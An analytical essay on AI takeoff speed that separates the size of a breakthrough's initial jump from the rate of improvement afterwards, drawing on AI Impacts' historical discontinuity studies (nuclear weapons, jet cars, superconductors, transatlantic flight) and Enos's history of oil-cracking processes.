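# Learning after a breakthrough and the speed of AI takeoff

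## The question: the jump or the improvement that follows

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that can do some valuable cognitive work to AI far beyond human ability, and its speed is measured by how long that transition takes. Writers define the start and end differently. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted calendar time from human-level AI to superintelligent AI, according to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, starts earlier, with AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. He ends with AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI).

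AI takeoff could be fast in two ways. Someone might find a new method that far outperforms everything before it from the day it first works, or a method that is unimpressive at first but that engineers then improve very fast. A breakthrough is the first working demonstration of a new method or principle, and the jump is the gain in performance that arrives with it. The improvement period is the time afterwards, when people refine the method, scale it up and make it useful. The rate of progress is how fast a performance measure grows per year, often given as a doubling time. For example, growth of 10% a year means a doubling about every seven years.

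In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) described a long argument among futurists over whether AGI will look like a breakthrough within a small group or like a continuous acceleration. He called these "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff", names that tie the size of the jump to the speed of the whole process. But size and speed can vary independently, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as the same.

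AI researchers often track progress by effective compute, which is the computation used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. If better algorithms halve this computation, the same machines supply twice the effective compute. A new training method that cut it a hundredfold on its first day would produce a jump in effective compute, while six or seven yearly halvings would produce the same saving gradually.

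### Size, rate and duration

Three quantities settle how far a technology has come at any time after a breakthrough: the size of the jump, the rate of progress afterwards, and how long that rate lasts. On a logarithmic scale they fit in one line:

log P(t) = log P₀ + J + g·t, for t up to T

P₀ is performance just before the breakthrough, and t is the number of years since. J is the logarithm of the factor by which the breakthrough raised performance. The rate g is the yearly growth in logarithmic units, and T is the time when that growth stops. After T, the last term stays at g·T. If the rate changes from year to year, the sum of each year's growth replaces g·t. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a tenfold gain adds the same amount from any starting level.

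J can be zero, or negative if the first working version is worse than the method it will later replace. When J is negative, buyers keep the old method for a while, and a chart of the best available performance bends only when the new method overtakes the old one, some time after the breakthrough.

To see how the initial jump trades off against later improvement, suppose technologies A and B both start with a performance of 1. A breakthrough in A raises its performance tenfold at once, after which it improves by 10% a year. A breakthrough in B produces no immediate jump, but B's performance then doubles every year.

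| Years since the breakthrough | A | B | B, if its growth stops after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 14.6 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 32 | 8 |
| 10 | 25.9 | 1,024 | 8 |

B overtakes A when its faster growth has made up for A's jump, which takes J divided by the difference between the two growth rates. In base-10 logarithms that is 1 / (0.301 − 0.041), or about 3.9 years. By year ten B is ahead by a factor of about forty. But if B stops growing after three years, it stays at 8 and never catches A, which has reached 13.3 by then and is still growing slowly. B's first three years are the same in both cases, so someone could measure the jump and the rate accurately at that point and still not know which technology would win.

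Making A's jump a hundredfold instead of tenfold only doubles the wait, to 7.7 years. The jump is added once, while the rate adds to the total every year, so the rate eventually matters more, but only if it lasts. Neither the jump nor the early rate establishes that it will.

Treating g as constant is a serious simplification for AI, because AI systems may come to do AI research and so change the rate at which they improve. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* therefore describes the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress in more detail, covering how sudden the shift is, how large the initial speed-up is, whether progress accelerates afterwards, how high the growth rate peaks, and where progress levels off. Most of that detail belongs in the last term of the equation, where g becomes a curve and T marks its end.

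Views on the jump and views on the rate of progress are also independent in the takeoff debate. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, has separate entries for a jump around human-level AI, for an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI until progress is close to vertical), and for the resulting economic growth. It lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of sudden takeoff, as expecting both the jump and the explosion, Paul Christiano as expecting only the explosion, and the economist Robin Hanson as expecting neither. Yet in the entry for Hanson's view, the economy doubles every few weeks or months, while an economy that grows 2% a year takes 35 years to double.

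### How much warning each path gives

Suppose AI becomes dangerous, or transforms the economy, at some particular level of performance. If the first version of a new method performs at or above that level, people get no warning from watching the method improve. If the first version reaches only a hundredth of that level, they have warning for as long as the method takes to improve a hundredfold. That is 6.6 years if performance doubles every year, under seven months if it doubles every month, and 48 years if it grows 10% a year. With yearly doubling, a first version ten times better would cut the warning to 3.3 years. If improvement stalls halfway, the warning turns out to be a false alarm.

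Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and to work out how to align AI with human aims. By this arithmetic, a weak first version leaves that time only if it also improves at a modest rate.

How much of the progress comes from the jump, and how much from the improvement that follows, also affects the distribution of power. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* connects large jumps with one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to impose its will on everyone else, and suggests that such an advantage arguably requires a large jump. A high enough rate of improvement might be sufficient instead. A six-month lead amounts to a factor of 1.4 with yearly doubling and 64 with monthly doubling. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*,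 thinks a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it turned into a centuries-long lead in weapons technology. That scenario requires the leader to be improving very fast, but not to have made a jump.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether early versions give useful warning. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build, so someone will build it first, and that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world. When they debated this in 2021, Yudkowsky granted that precursors always exist but denied that they help much. Before the first nuclear pile reached a self-sustaining chain reaction, there was a pile that had almost reached it, but only an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew somewhat more slowly. Chimpanzees, he said, have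 at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the environment.

Those examples raise two separate objections. The pile example is about timing, since the precursor existed but the remaining improvement happened so fast that there was only an hour's notice. The chimpanzee example is about effects, since a precursor can exist for a long time without doing anything noticeable. Together they show that a precursor can be similar in design to what follows without being close to it in time or impact. They don't show how often this happens, and Yudkowsky picked them to make a point. Christiano's claim is about what usually happens when many people are trying to make something useful, so a few striking exceptions can't settle it.

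### Gradual does not mean slow

A gradual takeoff has no large jump, while a slow takeoff takes a long time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the difference with Mount Everest, where the height changes only a little from one point to the next but the face is still too steep to ski down safely.

Davidson's best guess is that AGI needs about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks. Between the two, he expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year, and possibly a hundredfold. Closing the gap would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years at a hundredfold. He also takes seriously a gap of only tenfold, partly because human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Hundredfold growth would close that smaller gap in six months. None of these cases involves a jump. Davidson put about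 15% on a takeoff of less than a year even if AI progress is continuous throughout, though he warned that his probabilities were in flux.

The older vocabulary obscures this possibility. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon complains that people hear "slow" and infer that advanced AI is further off. He weakly expects it to arrive sooner on a smooth path, where early AI systems help build later ones, than on a path where AI contributes little to its own development until late. He proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the same point with a graph in which the gradual curve lies above the sudden one at every date.

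Yudkowsky rejects that graph because it assumes that both curves lead to superintelligence at about the same point. He thinks the date when superintelligence becomes achievable depends on how intelligence scales. In his version, the gradual curve starts rising a little before the sudden one peaks, but reaches the top later. So "gradual means sooner" holds only if the final goal is equally difficult in both scenarios. His objection doesn't rule out the weaker claim that a gradual rise can still be over in months.

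A self-reinforcing process can make a jump hard to distinguish from fast improvement. AI Impacts notes that if each advance in AI made the next one easier, no single step would strictly count as a discontinuity, since each would be only a little faster than the last. With enough acceleration, though, people living through it would experience something very like a jump. Technology A in the invented example is the opposite case, because it starts with a sudden jump and then improves slowly.

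### The same event on different measures

Performance can be measured in more than one way, although the discussion so far has treated it as one number, and the choice of measure can decide whether an event contains a jump. The usual way to compare jumps across technologies is by discontinuity, the number of years by which the new level arrived ahead of the previous trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a set of historical case studies, counts a discontinuity of more than ten years as moderate and one of more than a hundred as large. The number of years depends on how fast the measure was already growing as well as on the size of the jump. A tenfold jump equals about 24 years of progress on a measure that used to grow 10% a year, but only 3.3 years, below the ten-year threshold, on one that used to double every year.

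The size of a jump also depends on what is measured. AI Impacts separates features (a good characteristic, such as a ship's size) from proxies for performance (how well a thing does its main job) and proxies for value, which account for cost. Nuclear weapons amounted to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate in energy released per unit of weight, but they did not clearly represent any progress in explosive power for the money, although the evidence on cost is weak. Across the case studies, 13 of the 16 trends in product features contained a discontinuity of more than ten years, compared with 2 of the 6 trends in how well products did their job. These groups are small, and AI Impacts had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

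Every breakthrough is an infinite jump on a narrow enough measure, because the number of working examples goes from zero to one. AI Impacts sets such cases aside as common and uninteresting. The first aeroplane, for example, was already about forty feet wide, with no history of narrower ones, but that jump in width was unimportant. AI Impacts argues that if a new technology mattered a great deal from the start, some broader measure that people had already been improving would show it too. For AGI, that measure might be the ability to turn resources into profit. The test seems sensible, but it works only where somebody kept records of the broader measure.

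AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is an example from AI. Yudkowsky argues that it was only a small innovation over earlier AI technology, yet its performance at Go jumped above the previous trend.

The amount of work AI does in the economy could grow faster or slower than effective compute. Davidson argues that automating a fifth of a job may be nearly as hard as automating all of it, because most jobs are bundles of connected tasks arranged around one person with full context. A steady rise in capability could then produce a sudden rise in usefulness. But firms take time to adopt new tools, workers resist replacement and regulators hesitate, all of which slow deployment. Davidson therefore separates capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff. He roughly guessed that, if AI is aligned, it would take three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do them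 all, and the economy would take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of tasks to using it in more than 95%.

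## What happened to past technologies after their breakthroughs

Older technologies have long enough records to show how much progress came from jumps and how much from later improvement. AI Impacts gathered 38 trends from about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and book production, and looked for jumps in each. Because these trends were likely candidates for jumps, AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

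The researchers measured a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the old trend a new technology was. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. Those 200 units of progress would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers also judged by eye whether each point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend, and called it "robust" if it did.

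*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that ten events produced robust discontinuities of more than a century. They are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German long-range gun of the First World War), nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and a ceramic superconductor. On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one, and in trends that had any, the average share was 38%. The remaining progress includes smaller jumps and jumps in trends too noisy to judge, so not all of it was smooth.

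The 14% is also a poor estimate of J, the gain that arrives with a breakthrough, because most of the ten events came partway through an improvement period. Telegraphs already worked on land before anyone laid a cable across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been flying for sixteen years before one crossed the ocean nonstop, and the superconductor that set the record was the second of its class. Of the ten, only the nuclear weapon is clearly the first working demonstration of a new physical principle. Some of the progress that AI Impacts counts as discontinuous is therefore improvement that followed a breakthrough.

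### Faster progress afterwards

Grace noticed that the rate of progress changed fairly sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Twenty trends had a discontinuity of more than ten years, so 14 of those 20 changed pace at the same time, compared with at most one of the other 18. If the relationship is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming. Grace called this a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

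Part of the relationship between discontinuities and changes in the rate of progress may come from the method. In *Historic trends in light intensity*, for example, AI Impacts assumed that a new, faster trend had begun once two points in a row lay far above the old trend. A burst of progress in a sparse record can therefore count as both a discontinuity and a change of rate.

The table gives five cases in which the rate changed. The telecommunications figures come from *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), and the rest come from AI Impacts' case studies.

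| Measure | New method or machine | Rate before | Rate after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | Copper-oxide ceramics | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | 14 times |
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years | 2.4 times |
| Land speed record | Jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 times |
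| Flight airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2, a British jet | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 times |
| Telecommunications, bandwidth times distance | Optical fibre | Doubling in 6 years | Doubling in 2 years | 3 times |

All five sped up, but the figures are less comparable than they look.

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below some threshold temperature. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record rose from about 4 K (four degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to just under 30 K before 1986, roughly the highest temperature that theory at the time allowed. The first copper-oxide ceramic superconductor, found in 1986, reached 35 K. This was 26 years ahead of the trend, though the trend was uneven enough that Grace didn't count it as robust. A related ceramic reached 93 K the next year, 140 years ahead of the trend,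 and by 1988 the record was around 125 K. Grace sees the episode more as a change in the rate of progress than as a jump. I think the order of events supports her, because the breakthrough surprised mainly theorists and the big increase came afterward, from trying similar materials.

The published rate of 5.7 K a year is harder to interpret because it evidently averages a short burst of progress with a long flat stretch, and so matches neither. The record rose by about 45 K a year from 1986 to 1988, then stayed roughly flat for 27 years, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023).

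The land speed record shows more clearly how much of the gain came after the breakthrough. In September 1963 Craig Breedlove drove a jet car at 407 mph, breaking a record that had stood for 16 years (Michigan Public, 2024). That was only 13 mph faster than the old record of 394 mph. Rival jet cars reached 413 and then 434 mph by early October 1964, and Breedlove reached 600.6 mph in November 1965, according to Lynceans' *Land Speed Record*. The first jet car therefore accounted for about 6% of the 206 mph that jets added in just over two years. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* measures the rate of 164 mph a year only from 1964 through 1965, when a few drivers were trying to beat one another, and counts the 27 years from 1970 as a plateau.

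The airspeed figure has a different problem, because the later rate includes the jump itself. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* starts the fast period at the record before the Fairey Delta 2's 1956 flight, which added as much speed as 19 years of progress at the earlier rate of 16 mph a year. That jump of about 300 mph is roughly a quarter of the total gain between that starting record and 1965. Without it, the later rate would still be around 100 mph a year, six times the earlier one.

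AI Impacts has only one data point for books every fifty or a hundred years. It dates the printing press to 1492, about forty years too late, but the error hardly matters with data that coarse. The number of books jumped after the press, but no more than in some nearby centuries, and Grace thinks the clearer effect was faster growth from then on. Telecommunications had no discontinuity of more than ten years. Korzekwa isn't sure that fibre changed the trend, because a single curve with a steadily shortening doubling time also fits the whole record of more than 150 years.

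### How steady improvement produces a sudden record

Two of the century-scale discontinuities came from machines that had been improving gradually for years. The jumps appeared sudden because the machines didn't qualify for the record until they passed a threshold on some other measure.

Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster across the Atlantic for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. Grace points out that if the plane could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. It might not have been ahead at all, since she compares a plane's top speed with a ship's average. But early planes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing was some 1,600 miles. Planes got faster while engineers extended their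 range, but this didn't affect the transatlantic record until a plane could make the crossing. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours in a modified bomber, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts the flight as 351 years of progress in how fast a military payload could cross.

Writing the speeds as logarithms gives the size of such a leap:

leap in the record = (g_new − g_old) × (t* − t₀)

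Here g_new and g_old are the growth rates of the new and old methods, t₀ is the date when the new method matches the old one on the chosen measure, and t* is the date when it first passes the threshold. If planes and liners were about equally fast in 1903, a fourfold lead for planes in 1919 means that their speed relative to liners doubled about every eight years. If the new method passes the threshold as soon as it matches the old one, t* equals t₀ and the record bends upward without a leap.

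The ICBM followed a similar course, except that no slow version could have crossed the Atlantic. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when the engines stop, and Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. When the Soviet R-7 flew successfully in August 1957, the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes, a discontinuity of about 500 years. The jump was a surprise to people who watched only the transatlantic record, but someone plotting the speed and range of rockets in the 1950s could have forecast it, because they would have seen rocket speeds growing faster than aircraft speeds and known what speed an ocean crossing required.

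Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, independently checked two other histories. In record times for travelling around the world, he found four candidate jumps, including those when trains and liners replaced long expeditions, when aircraft replaced ships, and when Yuri Gagarin orbited in 1961. Gagarin's flight was one year ahead of a straight-line trend in travel time, but 27.5 years ahead of one in the logarithm of travel time. For the 1931 aeroplane record, where Sempere trusts his data most, the two methods give 11 and 40.5 years. He adds that nobody could have predicted rockets by extending the curve for ships, because the long-run pace came from new kinds of vehicle repeatedly replacing old ones.

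His other case was the Great Eastern, launched in 1858. AI Impacts put it about 400 years ahead of the trend in tonnage and displacement, using Royal Navy warships as a stand-in for ships in general. That figure shrinks to 11 or 13 years if the trend in warship size was hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself kept rising. Sempere used length instead and got 41 years, because no ship was longer until 1899. The ship was unusually large by all of these calculations, but their estimates of how far ahead it was differ by a factor of more than thirty, so I wouldn't rely on any single figure of this kind.

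The Great Eastern also shows that a jump is not always followed by a period of improvement. The ship ran at a loss for years, and shipbuilders took four decades to surpass it. Egyptian pyramids grew from 62.5 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### The nuclear case, split in two

Nuclear explosives are the best case for the importance of the jump. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Grace reports that chemical explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years. The nuclear bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 rated around 4,500, a gain of about 2,250-fold. Korzekwa reports that by 1960 some devices had a thousand times the energy density of the first nuclear weapon.

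In base-10 logarithms, the jump is 3.35 and the improvement over the next fifteen years is 3. So even in this famous technological discontinuity, the jump supplied only 53% of the total progress, and the other 47% came afterwards. A thousandfold gain in fifteen years means a doubling every year and a half. Chemical explosives improved fourfold per millennium, and at that pace the same gain would have taken about 5,000 years.

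The split depends on where one breakthrough ends and the next begins. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?*, almost all modern warheads are thermonuclear, using a fission bomb to set off a larger fusion explosion. Fusion was a second new method, so the thousandfold gain after 1945 didn't come only from refining the original design. Counting fusion as a separate breakthrough would move some of the 47% from improvement to a second jump, though these figures don't show how much.

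The split between the initial jump and later improvement is completely different when measured by cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for TNT itself, so the jump was slightly negative. A 2013 American plan for 3,000 weapons works out at about $400 per ton, roughly forty times cheaper than the early bombs, and all of that gain came after the breakthrough. These numbers are rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb and some of the 3,000 weapons were probably refurbished old ones.

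AI Impacts thinks the jump in energy per kilogram was so large more because of the enormous gap between the energy in atomic nuclei and the energy in chemical bonds than because of the chain reaction, which people often cite and which requires a minimum mass of material to run at all. Grace adds that physicists understood nuclear weapons were possible only after they were already worth a huge effort, and that the United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project. AI Impacts' earlier post *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* makes a similar argument that a country could have saved up for the weapons if they had become worth building only gradually, but America started almost as soon as it knew they were feasible.

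### Korzekwa's four patterns

Korzekwa, a physicist who worked on the investigation, drew four general patterns from the cases. He restricted them to advances that brought important new capabilities, such as flight, the laser, penicillin and the transistor. This excludes most of the tall buildings and big ships, which people built because they wanted to and could pay for them.

His first claim is that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first ship to cross the Atlantic using steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save its first patient, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. He explains that engineers often reach a milestone by giving up practicality. To get a bomber across the ocean in 1919, they had to maximise range and sacrifice nearly everything else,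 including the ability to carry bombs. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser partly because his rivals' more practical designs were harder to get working.

A technology's first version can work badly and still be a large discontinuity. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within about a month. But ships took more than a week to carry a message across the Atlantic, and AI Impacts puts the cable 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the time to send 140 characters. Grace calculates that a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Korzekwa's claim and the AI Impacts figure can both be right, because his claim is about practical value and the figure is only about the speed of a short message.

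Nuclear weapons are his clearest exception. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before their first test. Without those constraints, he thinks they would probably have first built a device that was useless as a weapon. He thinks something similar could happen with AI in a multi-billion-dollar state project, but he expects new AI methods in general to appear first in fairly poor systems.

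Progress also often speeds up after the breakthrough. The average speed of sailing ships across the Atlantic doubled over roughly 300 years. Steamships doubled theirs in about 50, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in under 40. Korzekwa suggests that the first version leaves many easy improvements undone, and that people learn much faster once they have something to work on. He doubts that this explains accelerations lasting many decades, as with steamships, and considers the pattern less robust than the claim that first versions are poor.

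Korzekwa also finds that major advances usually follow a period of quick progress by lesser-known means. Before penicillin, there was a drug so much better than its predecessors that people called it the "magic bullet". AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, partly because deaths were already falling. The telegraph and the aeroplane both crossed the Atlantic during a period of about a century when steamships cut the crossing time to a quarter. But Korzekwa admits that the pattern might be explained just by the fact that nearly everything sped up between 1700 and 2000.

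Experts tend to disagree about what will work until somebody demonstrates it. The engineers of the first Atlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long wires, which contributed to the cable's failure. Manhattan Project scientists made widely different estimates of the bomb's yield, and some expected it to fizzle. Doubts and misunderstandings about penicillin delayed its development by about ten years. If this holds generally, expert opinion is a poor guide to when a breakthrough will happen, though experts might be better at forecasting the improvement afterwards.

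Korzekwa wrote that his purpose was "to present claims, not to justify them". He had looked for counterexamples but had not done any serious statistical analysis, and he thought there was roughly a 50% chance that at least one of the four patterns was mostly wrong.

### What depends on the choice of cases and dates

Light intensity is one of Korzekwa's examples of acceleration, but his rate for the period before the acceleration is much faster than Grace's. Grace says the intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by around half a percent a year before the 1940s, doubling about every 140 years. Korzekwa gives an average doubling time of about ten years from 1800 to 1945. Korzekwa supplied the data for the AI Impacts case study, and the two rates differ because they start from different dates.

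AI Impacts started with a burning glass in 424 BC, assuming the lens was just strong enough to set plants alight with sunlight. Growth averaged about 0.4% a year over the nearly 2,400 years from then until 1943, most of which passed before magnesium flames and electric arc lamps existed. Korzekwa's window leaves out those slow centuries and runs to 1945, so it includes the argon flash, which the Manhattan Project developed to photograph explosions. The flash uses the shock wave from a high explosive to heat argon gas to about 25,000 K. AI Impacts counts it as a discontinuity of about 1,000 years, but a thousand years of growth at 0.4% is only a factor of about fifty. With a ten-year doubling time, the same increase would take less than sixty years.

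The first laser, in 1960, was not a discontinuity on AI Impacts' measure. Over the next 16 years, lasers raised the record for light intensity by ten orders of magnitude, doubling it about every six months, and then progress stopped for 19 years. Lasers could improve this much because they amplify light in an organised way and don't have to get hotter to get brighter. Progress clearly accelerated, whichever starting date is used. The doubling time shortened about twentyfold by Korzekwa's figures and about 130-fold by Grace's, which put the later growth at 90% a year. The case study gives growth of 190% a year from 1943 to 2008, but it also reports that intensity doubled about once a year over the five decades after the first laser. That fits 90% growth, so the 190% probably means that intensity was multiplied by 1.9 each year.

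A sceptic could object that almost any history will fit Korzekwa's first two patterns if the measure and dates can be chosen freely. For example, if the history of transatlantic flight starts in 1903, the first version was useless and improved quickly, but if it starts in 1919, the first version was centuries ahead of the ships. I think this objection somewhat weakens the claim that first versions are terrible, because "first version" is so flexible. It weakens the claim about acceleration less, because that claim still held for light when the window changed by a very large amount.

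Computer hardware is a more direct counterexample, which Korzekwa himself raises. Its performance rose remarkably smoothly through several major changes in the underlying technology, with no visible jump or change in rate. In the data AI Impacts examined, particle accelerators, chess programs and image recognition also had no discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

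The selection of cases matters more, because both sets of conclusions come largely from the same sample. Korzekwa's technologies mostly began as suggestions for the discontinuity project, where the researchers favoured advances with a clear measure of progress. Technologies that improved by small steps, with no recognisable first version, were unlikely to be included. This probably inflates the 14% share for jumps. It may also exaggerate the later acceleration, since people tend to nominate inventions they remember as turning points. Sempere sees the same problem in his own study of the Great Eastern, which he examined because someone had found it surprising. He suggests working through a list of the branches of engineering and science to get a better base rate.

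## Where improvement after an invention comes from

Oil refining is a useful case for studying how people improve an invention once it works, because refiners replaced one successful method with another several times. The methods were all forms of cracking, which splits the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones that work as petrol. *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (Enos, 1962) traces nine cracking processes that companies introduced between 1913 and 1950.

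He divided the progress of each process into two phases. The alpha phase runs from the invention, through work in the laboratory and pilot plant, to the first commercial plant. The beta phase is the improvement after that, and it has three sources: companies build larger units, they adopt advances made by other industries, and their staff get better at running the process.

Enos's alpha phase includes some improvement as well as the jump. The French inventor Eugene Houdry first made petrol from heavy oil with a catalyst in 1927, but the first commercial plant didn't open until 1936. Enos counts those nine years of development in the alpha phase, even though they went into improving a process Houdry had already demonstrated. Any gain measured at the end of the phase therefore tends to overstate the jump.

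### The wait for a first commercial plant

A nine-year wait between invention and first commercial use was fairly typical. Across the eleven inventions behind the cracking processes, the median wait was 11 years and the range was 3 to 24. Enos also collected 35 inventions from many industries. Their average wait was 13.6 years, but the median was only eight, because a few very long waits, such as 79 years for the fluorescent lamp and 56 for the gyrocompass, raise the average. Waits seemed to be shorter when the inventor also tried to bring the product to market.

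These figures cover only inventions that eventually succeeded, and Enos chose the 35 because their dates were easy to find. He also warns that picking the one invention behind a commercial process is quite arbitrary.

A long wait can come from a lack of economic incentive rather than from technical difficulty. Kline and Rosenberg point out in *An Overview of Innovation* that chemists had done most of the basic research for synthetic rubber before the First World War. Natural rubber was so cheap between the wars that synthetic rubber wasn't worth developing. Then the Second World War cut off much of the natural supply, the military paid for development, and costs fell far enough for synthetic rubber to keep a market in peacetime.

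### Four cracking processes compared

For four of the processes, Enos calculated how much labour, fuel, raw material and capital went into 100,000 ton-miles of transport. He measured this at the end of each alpha phase and, where he had the data, again at or near the end of the beta phase. The Burton process heated oil in batches and had to stop every day or so for cleaning, while the Tube and Tank process ran continuously. Houdry's process added a catalyst, and the Fluid process used the catalyst as a powder. The table shows his figures as percentage changes and separates the improvement within each process from the change due to switching to the next one.

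| Step | Labour | Fuel | Raw material | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton improves, 1913–22 | −84% | −46% | −38% | −23% |
| Switch to Tube and Tank, 1922 | +35% | −19% | +6% | −31% |
| Tube and Tank improves, 1922–38 | −64% | −29% | −42% | −46% |
| Switch to Houdry, 1938 | +7% | −68% | +25% | +43% |
| Houdry improves, then switch to Fluid, 1938–42 | −83% | +128% | −26% | −38% |
| Fluid improves, 1942–55 | −50% | −67% | −27% | +50% |

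Improvement within a process reduced every input except capital for the Fluid process, while switching between processes had much more mixed effects. The Fluid exception is probably due to inflation, because Enos gives capital in current dollars and his index of refinery construction costs rose 2.2-fold between 1942 and 1955. Adjusted for that rise, the Fluid process's capital per unit of output fell by about a third.

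Labour fell from 56 hours in 1913 to 0.4 in 1955. On a logarithmic scale, improvement within processes accounted for 72% of that saving, 80% of the saving in fuel and 98% of the saving in raw material. It accounted for about half of the saving in capital, without adjusting for inflation. These shares are probably too low, because the 1942 figures for the Houdry process are missing and any improvement in it by then is counted as part of the switch to Fluid. But the shares also leave out the advantage of the first Burton plant over having no commercial cracking, which may have been the largest jump in the series.

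Costs followed a similar pattern. In 1958, Enos studied four new refining processes, including thermal and catalytic cracking. Kline and Rosenberg report that he found average cost reductions of 4.5% a year from the beta phase, compared with 1.5% a year from the alpha phase. Costs halve in about 15 years at the faster rate and 46 years at the slower one. *Managing process innovation through incremental improvements*, a 1994 article on the same industry, also found higher returns from improvements than from the initial innovations, even though its present-value model gave less weight to money earned later.

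Improving a process also saved different inputs than introducing a new one did. Wages rose relative to the prices of other inputs over the whole period, and refiners improving a process nearly always cut labour the most. Yet the new processes of 1922 and 1938 needed more labour than the improved versions of the processes they replaced. Enos thinks that improvement partly follows prices, because companies replace whatever is scarce, but that the technology itself probably determines what a new process saves.

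### How fluid cracking became valuable

The vessels in a Houdry plant had to alternate between cracking oil and burning carbon off the catalyst, and the best conditions for one job were wrong for the other. In the Fluid process, the powdered catalyst moved between two vessels that each did a single job continuously. W. W. Odell, an independent inventor, applied for the original patent on the powdered bed in 1929. A group led by Standard Oil of New Jersey did most of the development between 1938 and 1942, trying to get around Houdry's patents.

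According to Enos's later account in *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, the process was no more profitable than existing ones when it arrived in 1942. He wrote that realising its potential took the next fifty years and a stream of improvements, none as ingenious as the original idea. Measured by profit, then, J was about zero, and nearly all the gain came in the improvement period.

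This is slightly puzzling, because the first Fluid plant needed only about a sixth as much labour as the first Houdry plant had four years earlier. The Fluid plant used more than twice as much fuel, which may be part of the explanation. Refiners may also have improved the Houdry process enough by 1942 to close much of the gap.

### Scale, borrowed advances and experience

Larger units save money because the cost of equipment rises more slowly than its capacity. Landau and Rosenberg (1991), in *Innovation in the Chemical Processing Industries*, describe a "six-tenths rule" that chemical engineers use, in which capital cost rises only six-tenths as fast as capacity. Engineers usually write it as

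cost ∝ capacity^0.6

If a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6, doubling capacity multiplies the cost by about 1.5, so each unit of capacity costs about 24% less. But Landau and Rosenberg argue that engineers can often design a larger plant only after long experience with the problems of a smaller one. The savings that seem to come from size therefore come partly from learning, and the two effects are hard to separate.

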